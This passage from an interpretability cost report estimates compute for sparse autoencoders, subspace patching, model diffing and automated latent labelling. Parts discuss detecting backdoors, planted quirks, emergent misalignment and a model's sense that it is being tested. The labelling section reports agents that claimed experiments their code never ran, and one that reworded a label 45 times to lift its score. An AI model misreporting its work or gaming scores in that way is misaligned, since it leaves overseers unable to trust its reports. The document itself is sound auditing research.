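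Wang and colleagues also found more dead latents where activations filled fewer dimensions. An SAE usually starts with random directions, many of which point mostly along dimensions where the activations hardly vary. Wang and colleagues instead started the directions inside the subspace that the activations use, and chose an optimizer that updates only active latents. For an SAE with a million latents on attention outputs, the share of dead latents fell from 87% to under 1%. A dictionary of the same size then has over seven times as many working latents for about the same compute. On the residual stream, the new starting directions make little difference.

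A small fixed subspace misses most of what is in the residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets aside the direction of greatest variance and measures how much of the remaining variance the next 64 principal components miss. They miss 69% on Llama-3.1-8B and between 52% and 74% on five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. An SAE with the same number of coefficients misses only 25% on Llama-3.1-8B, because it can use different directions for each token.

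Random directions are an alternative when nobody knows which ones matter. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) and *Compressed Dictionary Learning* (2018) both use them to save compute, though neither was about language models. The justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In the form that *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) gives, some projection onto q dimensions preserves every squared distance among m points to within a fraction ε, as long as

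q ≥ 8 ln(m) / ε²

For a billion activations and 512 dimensions, the lemma allows errors of up to 57% (ε = 0.57). Guaranteeing errors of at most 10% would take 16,600 dimensions, more than twice the reference model's width. Typical errors at 512 dimensions are much smaller, around 6%, but unrelated latents would overlap nearly four times as much as at full width. A random projection therefore blurs all features somewhat instead of removing some completely.

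Gradients can direct the analysis towards whatever affects the model's output. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses them to choose which tokens and layers an SAE trains on, without fixing a set of directions. The model predicted the next token better when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its original activations. The paper attributes this to the SAE dropping parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction.

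That would be a drawback in safety work, because a model's representation that it is probably being tested may have no effect on the next token and still influence what the model does later. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, which roughly doubles the compute for each token scored this way.

### A small dictionary on the reference model

Suppose an analyst projects one layer's residual stream onto 512 directions and trains 100,000 latents on a billion tokens. Training the dictionary takes

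12 × 100,000 × 512 × 1e9 = 6.1e17 FLOP

or 20 minutes on one H100. That is about 90,000 times less than for the dictionary with 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens. But running the model on a billion tokens takes 6.4e19 FLOP, or 36 H100-hours, which is 99% of the total. The table also shows the same small dictionary without the projection.

| | 16 million latents, full width | 100,000 latents, full width | 100,000 latents, 512 directions |
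|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| FLOP to train the dictionary | 5.5e22 | 8.6e18 | 6.1e17 |
| FLOP to run the model | 2.6e21 | 6.4e19 | 6.4e19 |
| Total cost at $3 per H100-hour | $96,000 | $121 | $108 |
| Memory for training, at 16 bytes per weight | 3.7 TB | 23 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Disk space for activations | 573 TB | 14 TB | 1 TB |
| Encoder compute as a share of a forward pass | 360% | 2.2% | 0.17% |

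Almost all the savings come from using fewer latents and tokens. The projection saves only $13. If the layer is halfway through the model, stopping the forward pass there saves about $53.

The projection helps more with storage and with running the dictionary. At $20 per TB per month, storing the full activations for a month costs about $290, more than the $107 cost of recomputing them. Storing only their projection onto the 512 directions costs $20. At a trillion tokens a day, encoding all live traffic with the dictionary would cost about $180 a day with the projection and $2,400 without it.

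Since the forward passes take most of the compute, it makes sense to reuse them. A hundred of these small dictionaries, on different layers or subspaces, could share the same passes and would only double the total compute. But the analyst has to choose the subspaces before discarding the full activations, because changing them later means running the model again.

### Less data

Training SAEs on text from one field takes fewer tokens, and therefore less compute to run the model. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Google DeepMind trained its general SAEs for the same models on roughly a hundred times as many tokens. The medical SAEs still explained 15–20% more of the variance than general SAEs of the same width.

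On the reference model, a medical SAE with 65,000 latents would cost about $6, compared with $130 for a general SAE of the same width. Running the model accounts for over 90% of the $6.

The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear. On the same text, several of the general SAE's active latents stood for common words such as "often" and "get". An automated test scored these about as highly as the medical ones, so a good interpretability score doesn't mean that a latent is useful.

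The advantage may come partly from the format of the text. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues deliberately gave all the text a uniform structure. The widest SAEs also had little training data, with fewer than 50 tokens for each of their million latents. General SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B worked with roughly 1,200 distinct activations per latent. At that ratio, 49 million tokens would be enough for about 40,000 latents.

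Restricting the data to one domain could save far more when the goal is to find rare concepts. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would cost about $85 million on one layer of the reference model. If the same concept appears once in a million tokens of specialised text, a million latents should be enough, and they would cost about $1,650. But training them would take around 6.6 billion tokens of such text, and that much may not exist on a topic like planning a cyberattack.

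Searching general web text for relevant passages to train on can help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) does this for physics by matching passages on meaning, which worked better than matching keywords. The resulting SAE had latents for many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE trained on unselected web text.

An analyst who already has a general SAE can add a small specialised one to it. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE to predict what the general one fails to reconstruct on text from the new domain, then adds the two outputs. Retraining the general SAE on that text could damage the latents it already has. On the reference model, running a general SAE with 262,000 latents to compute its reconstruction errors would add about 6% to the compute of each forward pass.

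### What a restriction hides and how to check

If P is the projection onto the chosen subspace, each activation splits into two parts:

x = Px + (I − P)x

The dictionary never receives (I − P)x, the part of the activation outside the subspace. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to the subspace, the results are the same whether or not the feature is active. When the analyst keeps 512 of 7,168 dimensions, a direction unrelated to the subspace loses on average 13/14 of its squared length. Choosing the subspace from known concepts therefore makes the dictionary much less able to find unexpected ones.

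Restricting the data has a similar effect. An SAE trained on cybersecurity text is unlikely to learn a latent for something the model represents only in conversations about biology. Training on general text also restricts what an SAE learns. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did.

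Several inexpensive tests can show how much is missing:

- **Variance left out.** The analyst divides the variance of (I − P)x by the variance of x. It is best to exclude the direction of greatest variance first, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, because a few huge activations can make the result look too good.
- **Loss with only the subspace.** The analyst replaces (I − P)x with its average and measures how much worse the model predicts text. On a million tokens, this takes about two minutes on one H100 for the reference model. A small change in loss is only weak evidence that nothing important is missing, since ScopeSAE lowered the loss by discarding information.
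- **Probes on the remainder.** If a probe can detect deception from (I − P)x nearly as well as from x, the subspace has left out information about deception. Each probe costs about $1 in compute, plus the labels, and checks only one known concept.
- **Predicting the error.** O'Neill and colleagues tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts an SAE's reconstruction error. If it predicts the error well, the SAE has probably missed some linear features. The errors of the medical SAEs were smaller and harder to predict than those of the general SAEs.

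A specialised SAE also needs to be tested on text from outside its domain. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that medical SAEs cover medical questions well, but they don't show how much those SAEs would miss in a conversation about computer code.

### Patching a subspace

Researchers can also patch a subspace instead of a whole component, to test whether the model uses the information in it. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation to

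x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x using three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant (always zero). Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in the value from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch turns variation in h₁ into activity in h₂, which wrongly makes this direction appear to be where the network stores its input.

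They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Maria and Tom. They trained one direction in an MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream to carry information about the order of the names. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed |
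|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP slightly improved the model's performance. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part of the trained direction reduced its effect only to 127.5%.

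The same problem could occur in the reference model. The nine experts active on a token have 18,432 neurons in total and write to a stream of width 7,168, so at least 11,264 dimensions of their activation space are disconnected. A single expert has 2,048 neurons, fewer than the width of the stream, so patching within one expert should be safer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that removing the disconnected part also makes the correct direction in the three-unit example look wrong. Patching along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after the removal. They argue that real activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation can include such directions.

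Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by half without changing any prediction, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

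Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the logit difference by about half matters even if it rarely changes the prediction by itself. They also acknowledge that in the three-unit network, which direction is true and which is misleading depends on the choice of coordinates.

The two groups' results largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the MLP direction changed about 4% of predictions and the residual-stream direction changed 70%. The groups disagree mainly about how to interpret a weak effect in an MLP. Choosing a subspace by its effect on the output is safer in the residual stream than in an MLP.

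Wu and colleagues' counterexample shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a sufficient test. A researcher should also try the direction on new prompts, count how many predictions change, and compare the effect with that of patching the whole component. With 1,000 pairs of 1,000-token prompts and four patched runs per pair, these checks would take less than ten minutes on one H100 for the reference model.

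## Restricting the analysis to what training changed

An analyst can also study only what differs between a model and an earlier version of itself. Researchers call this model diffing, after the diff tools that list which lines of a program an update changed. Anthropic points out that no programmer would reread a million lines of code to approve an update that changed 50 of them.

Finetuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot or a specialist, is often short. A run on 40,000 documents of 500 tokens covers 20 million tokens, or 1/775,000 of what the reference model processed in pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect finetuning to make changes of limited scope, which could be easier to study than the whole model, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. But they considered the evidence inconclusive on whether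 finetuning mostly repurposes existing abilities.

The compute per token goes up because the model versions from before and after training both have to process the same text. On the reference model, that takes 2 × 6.4e10 = 1.3e11 FLOP per token. Any saving has to come from using fewer tokens or a smaller dictionary, so it depends on how much the training changed.

### Subtracting average activations

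The cheapest procedure involves no training. The analyst runs both versions on the same ordinary text and subtracts the average activations at each position j:

δ_j = (average of h_new at position j) − (average of h_old at position j)

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) used the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and one middle layer. On the reference model, this takes 50,000 × 1.3e11 = 6.4e15 FLOP, or 13 seconds on one H100, and costs about a cent. The two versions of the model can run one after the other on the same 32 chips, since the analyst needs to keep only five average vectors from each.

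The team read each vector by inserting it into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model would name whatever the vector represented. They also steered the model by adding the vectors to its activations while it answered 20 unrelated prompts, looking for the highest strength that still gave coherent text. Trying seven strengths at all five positions, with 500-token answers, would cost about 40 cents on the reference model.

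The tests used 33 "model organisms", models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a known quirk. These were made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. One had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its vectors produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An AI agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model's finetuning was for. With the vectors' results and five test prompts, it identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The relative gap was wider for specific details, where the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

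These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learned to lean towards one subject all the time because every training document was about it. When they undid the change along δ, the Qwen and Llama models they tested got worse at predicting the finetuning documents but better at predicting ordinary text. When they mixed in as much ordinary text as finetuning text, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The mixing also sometimes weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to create.

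Ordinary chat tuning left few traces or none. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how interpretable such models are depends strongly on how researchers trained them. The subtraction costs a cent, so it is always worth trying, but researchers can conclude very little from finding nothing in a model with broad and varied finetuning.

A developer can also repeat the measurement during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) averages the activations on 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and uses the drift to predict misalignment. At 100 tokens per prompt, each checkpoint of the reference model would take 1.5 seconds on one H100. The predictor also needs 100 to 160 checkpoints with known misalignment scores, and measuring those scores probably takes much more compute than collecting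 the activations.

### Comparing the models neuron by neuron

A neuron keeps its place in the network during finetuning, so an analyst can directly compare the neuron before and after. A first comparison needs only the weights. Computing the angle between each routed neuron's old and new weights takes about 6 FLOP per weight, or 6e12 FLOP in total, less than the reference model uses to process 100 tokens. The two sets of weights take up 4.2 TB, so loading them takes far longer than the arithmetic.

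Comparing what the neurons do on 10 million tokens of text takes 1.3e18 FLOP and costs about $2. In a mixture-of-experts model, an average routed neuron would run on about 200,000 of those tokens, but finetuning may also change which tokens the router sends to an expert. The analyst then has to check whether a neuron's average activation changed because the neuron itself changed or because it received different tokens.

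In their second post, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Their test models had planted behaviours of three kinds:

- backdoors, where a particular trigger sets off the behaviour
- emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of bad answer makes the model misbehave more widely
- subliminal learning, as with the cat-loving model

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, including when the auditor used methods that work from the weights. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses the functions neurons already had after pretraining. If this holds generally, an analyst can keep most existing descriptions of the base model's neurons. But these models also had planted behaviours, so the worry about unrealistically narrow training still applies.

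They then examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the more general ones seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. A test that consists only of questions could easily miss this.

### Training or adapting a dictionary

When finetuning changes many things at once, one average vector mixes them all together. An SAE trained on the token-by-token differences can try to separate them. For each token, its input is

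Δa = a_new − a_old

and it works like any other SAE from there. A crosscoder instead takes the two activations side by side. It gives each latent one score and two decoder directions, one for each version of the model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs on a small model of width 960, where the crosscoder's input has 1,920 numbers. This doubling applies to both the encoder and the decoder, so a crosscoder takes 24nd FLOP per token to train instead of 12nd.

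The table lists their compute requirements for one layer of the reference model. The smaller token count comes from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations. The larger dictionary is the same size as the one OpenAI trained on GPT-4 activations.

| What the analyst trains | FLOP per token | 65,000 latents, 100 million tokens | 16 million latents, 40 billion tokens |
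|---|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary, adapted on a tenth of the tokens | 2N + 12nd | $1 | $9,600 |
| New SAE on the new version alone | 2N + 12nd | $12 | $96,000 |
| SAE on the differences | 4N + 12nd | $22 | $100,000 |
| Crosscoder on both versions | 4N + 24nd | $23 | $192,000 |

Neither comparison method takes less compute than training a new SAE with the same dictionary size. A difference SAE saves compute only if the changes fit into a much smaller dictionary than the whole model would need, which is plausible after a short finetuning run. A crosscoder can't use as small a dictionary because it also has to reconstruct everything the two versions of the model share.

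The easiest way to save compute is to adapt an existing dictionary. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues started with the pretrained models' dictionaries and continued training them on chats in which the Gemma models had written the responses. These dictionaries converged faster than ones trained from scratch, and earlier DeepMind work had found that few latents usually need replacing. The one-tenth figure in the table is an assumption, because McDougall and colleagues don't report how many tokens they saved.

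Having the model write the training text costs extra. Generating 10 million tokens with the reference model at a tenth of normal speed costs about $11, which cancels the saving for the small dictionary. For dictionaries with 262,000 latents on all 61 layers, adapting on 800 million tokens would cost about $2,800 in total, compared with $19,000 for training from scratch.

An adapted dictionary changes because both the model and the text are new, but the analyst wants only the changes that come from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a staged procedure that helps separate the two, using three short training runs instead of one. The analyst trains the dictionary on the old model with the finetuning text, then on the new model with the old text, and finally on the new model with the finetuning text.

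Sometimes the old dictionary works without adaptation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports training one SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base model of GPT-4o and applying it to versions with further training. Training a dictionary of that width on the reference model would cost roughly $4,400, and using it to compare two versions on 10 million tokens would cost about $3. However, the old dictionary may have no latent for a concept that finetuning created.

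To search such a comparison for the cause of an unexpected behaviour, OpenAI picks the latents whose activity differs most between the two models, steers with each one, and has a language model grade the answers. If each latent needs 100 answers of 500 tokens at one steering strength, and the grader is as large as the reference model, testing 1,000 latents would cost about $64 and testing all 2.1 million would cost $134,000. OpenAI tests only the shortlist because of the cost, and warns that the latents that differ most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

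### Crosscoders and false "new" latents

Crosscoders seem to offer a direct answer to what finetuning added. If a latent's decoder direction for the old model has shrunk to zero, only the new model uses it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that this inference often fails with the usual training penalty. For latent j, the penalty is

f_j × (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖)

where f_j is the latent's score and d_j,old and d_j,new are its two decoder directions.

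If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the old one, removing the latent's direction for the old model can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The latent then looks new. The penalty is also the same whether one latent writes to both models or two identical latents write to one model each. A crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a "new" latent and an "old" one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with exactly the same direction.

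Their check measures how strongly the supposedly new direction appears in the old model's activations whenever the latent fires. It fits the latent's contribution to each model's activations by least squares and takes the ratio of the two fitted strengths. This simplifies to

ν_j = Σ f_j (d_j,new · h_old) / Σ f_j (d_j,new · h_new), summed over tokens

A ratio near 0 means the concept is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Applying the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error shows which of the two problems occurred. The researchers used 50 million tokens, which would cost about $11 on the reference model.

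They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. The ordinary crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them failed the check. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents in each batch, instead of applying the penalty, had almost none of these problems, because splitting a shared concept into two latents wastes one of the limited places. It also found more latents that really were specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse. This fix adds negligible compute, so there is little reason to use the old penalty.

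Crosscoders can miss the effects of narrow finetuning, because a small change contributes little to the total reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training loss that prioritises directions that differ between the models. On 10 finetuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it outperformed other SAE-based methods and found latents that caused the trained behaviours. But it only matched methods that need no dictionary, so the compute needed to train one is hard to justify for narrow changes.

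Comparing the models' answers may be enough for many purposes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model to describe the differences between two models' outputs worked about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually picked out more abstract differences. With 1,000 prompts and 500-token answers, this would cost just over $1 on the reference model. But it depends on prompts that bring out the change, whereas the activation differences revealed a love of cats on unrelated text.

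### Where the saving ends

Difference methods subtract one version of the model from the other, so anything the two share cancels out. If a model learned to recognise safety tests in pretraining and finetuning didn't change that ability, no difference method will find it. A crosscoder does represent the ability, but among the shared latents, and an analyst who has to go through those is back to explaining the whole model. A backdoor added in finetuning may also be hard to find if none of the text used in the comparison contains its trigger.

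A behaviour that finetuning introduced can still depend mostly on computation the base model already had. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders to approximate how each MLP's computation changed when a model learned to reason at length. In a model with 7 billion parameters, writing "wait" and reconsidering involved about 5,600 of the transcoder latents, or 2.5%. This behaviour still relied largely on the base model's computation, so explaining it also required tracing paths through the base model. Many of the other latents fired on text unrelated to the structure of reasoning, which suggests that the training changed more than its purpose would imply.

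Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can run much longer than ordinary finetuning, but there is little evidence on how much it changes the model. An early experiment in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On a set of safety prompts, the activations differed by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. Differences this small are not far above the rounding error of 2-byte numbers, so averages over many tokens are more reliable than single-token differences.

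The same experiment included distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's. If the two activation vectors are equally long, their difference is 28% to 65% as long as either one. A dictionary for a difference that large might need nearly as many latents as one for the whole model, and the saving would disappear.

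The paper cautions that its reinforcement-learning models had barely changed, so they are not evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Nobody seems to have published a test on a frontier-scale model after a long reinforcement-learning run. Before paying for a dictionary, an analyst can check how much a particular model changed by measuring the size of the differences, which costs about a cent.

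All of these methods also need the earlier version of the model. Moonshot released both the base and the finished version of Kimi K2, but according to *BODHI* (2026), the vendors of popular models don't release the checkpoints in between, and its researchers had to train most of theirs themselves. The missing checkpoints matter less when the change is narrow and recent. In tests on five false facts, Minder, Slocum and colleagues' agent did about as well comparing the finetuned chat model with the original base model, even though the difference included all of the chat training. Outsiders usually have neither version of a closed model.

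A developer can keep its own checkpoints fairly cheaply. A hundred copies of the reference model take up 210 TB, which costs about $4,200 a month at $20 per TB. But a newly pretrained model has no earlier version, and its activations don't share coordinates with its predecessor's, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. A crosscoder can still compare the two, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* did with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but it takes twice as much compute as an SAE of the same size on the new model alone.

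## Labelling and checking what was found

Training a dictionary with 16 million latents produces 16 million unlabelled directions. At one minute per direction, a person working full time would need more than 130 years to go through them, regardless of the model's size. In practice, language models do most of the labelling.

### How a model writes and scores a label

The usual tool is Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Delphi first runs the model and its dictionary over a large body of text and records where each latent fires. They used 10 million tokens, and 15% of the latents in one 131,000-latent SAE never fired on that text.

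A wider dictionary needs more text. With 32 active latents per token, a latent in the 16-million-latent dictionary would fire 20 times on average in 10 million tokens. Processing a billion tokens would raise the average to 2,000 and cost about $490 on the reference model, mostly for running the encoder.

Delphi then gives a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and prompts it for a short description. Descriptions based only on the strongest firings tend to be too narrow, while those based on a sample from the whole range of firing strengths can be too broad.

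The last step is to test the description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the oldest test, simulation. Using only the description, a model predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

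Detection is an easier test, in which the judge reads whole excerpts and says which ones make the latent fire. In a variant called fuzzing, certain tokens in each excerpt are marked and the judge says whether the latent fires on them. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from both tests and from simulation with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the two tests that take less compute seem to lose little accuracy.

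### The price of 16 million labels

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. These prices seem to cover testing each label on only five excerpts. Thorough testing costs far more than labelling. A million labels cost $200, and testing them all by detection on 100 excerpts each costs about $5,900, according to Paulo and colleagues' figures.

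Prices have fallen since. *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Suppose an analyst spends 5,000 tokens on each latent:

16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

By EleutherAI's token counts, 5,000 tokens, about 100 of them output, are enough to write one label and test it on 25 excerpts. The total cost is $7,840 for input and $800 for output, or about $8,600. That is 9% of the $96,000 cost of training the dictionary, or 43% of the $20,000 that training would cost with sparse kernels. The table gives the cost of other choices at the same token prices.

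| What the analyst buys for each latent | Tokens per latent | Cost for 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| A label without a test | 1,000 | $1,800 |
| A label and detection on 25 excerpts | 5,000 | $8,600 |
| Detection on 100 excerpts | 17,200 | $29,000 |
| Fuzzing on 100 excerpts | 19,800 | $33,000 |
| Simulation on 100 excerpts, one token at a time | 544,000 | $1.2 million |

A stronger labeller can easily cost more than the dictionary. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25 per million tokens in June 2026, 50 times the price of Haiku 5.5. At that price, the $8,600 job would cost $430,000. Any model that reasons at length before answering would also produce many more output tokens than these estimates assume. Paulo and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels little better than those of Llama 3.1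 70B, so the extra expense is hard to justify for a first pass.

Labelling takes a larger share of the budget for narrower dictionaries, because training compute grows faster than the number of latents. Labelling a million latents on one layer would cost about $540, a third of the cost of training. The suite with 262,000 latents on each of the 61 layers has 16 million latents in total, so labelling them would add $8,600 to the $19,000 for training.

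### Labels that pass an easy test

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but testing it on random text would hardly reveal the problem. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, only 0.3% of random 32-token excerpts contain it. The judge would accept every excerpt in which the latent fires and correctly reject 99.7% of the others. But if only a tenth of the uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't", nine out of ten of the judge's predicted firings would be wrong.

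The same caution applies to the 95% accuracy that Goodfire reported for its agents' neuron descriptions in November 2026, since that test also used random text. According to Paulo and colleagues, an SAE latent typically fires in fewer than one excerpt in 10,000, so a label with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least 500 false alarms for every real firing. The label could still help someone reading a graph, but it would be useless as a detector. Neurons fire more often than latents, so their labels would produce fewer false alarms per real firing.

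Goodfire's simulation test, which gave a score of 73%, is harder to pass with a vague description, but it covers only strong firings. Tigges and colleagues also report that text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This test would catch many broad labels, but not a narrow one that describes only a neuron's strongest trigger.

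Near misses test a label better than random text does. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write prompts that should make the latent fire if its label is right, and closely related prompts that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either rate is low. If only a tenth of the prompts written for "the word stop" made the latent fire, the label would score at most 18%.

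Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's labels for 50 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 failed. Seven didn't match the latent's range of firing, seven described the input when the latent was about the model's next word, two were wrong, and three were too wordy or unclear.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then had interpretability researchers label 27 latents with full access to steering and test prompts. The researchers' labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For one latent, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a researcher's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think careful qualifications confuse the judge, and suspect that many latents have no clean one-sentence description. Either way, choosing labels by detection score alone would favour the vaguer ones.

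A label can also correctly describe what makes a latent fire but miss how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of their "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Liu and colleagues found that the input and output descriptions had different meanings for 71% of the latents where both descriptions were reliable. For example, a latent might fire on cats and promote words like "cute". Anyone choosing latents for steering therefore needs the output description too.

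### Agents as labellers

An agent can test a label by writing new prompts and running the model on them, then revise the label if the latent doesn't fire as predicted. In one example from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the one-shot label was about "knowledge and understanding" of technology, but the agent found that the latent responded to informal French.

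With gpt-4o-mini, this took 16,867 tokens and $0.006 per latent, compared with 727 tokens and $0.0002 for a one-shot label. Doing this for 16 million latents would cost about $98,000, roughly as much as training the dictionary.

The French example shows that agents can fix a bad label, but how often the extra work helps is less clear. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with gpt-4o-mini. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. These win rates therefore don't show that agents usually improve a label.

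More thorough agents cost too much to run on a whole dictionary. Liu and colleagues' agent describes each latent's input, its output and the connection between them, using about 758,000 tokens per latent. Running it on 16 million latents would cost $1.2 million at Haiku 5.5's input price alone. The agent's output descriptions scored 67%, compared with 28% for a one-shot method that uses 4,840 tokens. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used 13.3 million tokens per latent with an unlimited budget and scored 55% on a smaller sample.

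Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent and did no better than Delphi, averaging 82% against Delphi's 84%. In one run, it reworded its label 45 times, trying to raise its score by 2%, without investigating further. A FAR.AI talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a worse failure, in which agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect when their code showed they had not. So a person or another program has to rerun at least a sample of an agent's experiments.

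### Reading attribution graphs

The researcher time needed to interpret an attribution graph costs far more than the compute. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding one of its circuits took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, put full annotation at one to two researcher-hours. At $100 an hour, annotating a graph costs $100 to $200, while computing it for a 100-token prompt costs about $0.25 on the reference model.

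Much of this time goes into sorting the latents into groups with the same role, such as those related to Texas. Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to do this. The model describes each latent using five excerpts and the output words that the latent most affects. It then groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest to groups in batches, and merges or drops groups. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40–80 latents and $0.60 for one of about 585. At the same rate per latent, annotating 5,000 nodes from a 10,000-token prompt would cost about $5, as much as it costs to compute that part of the graph.

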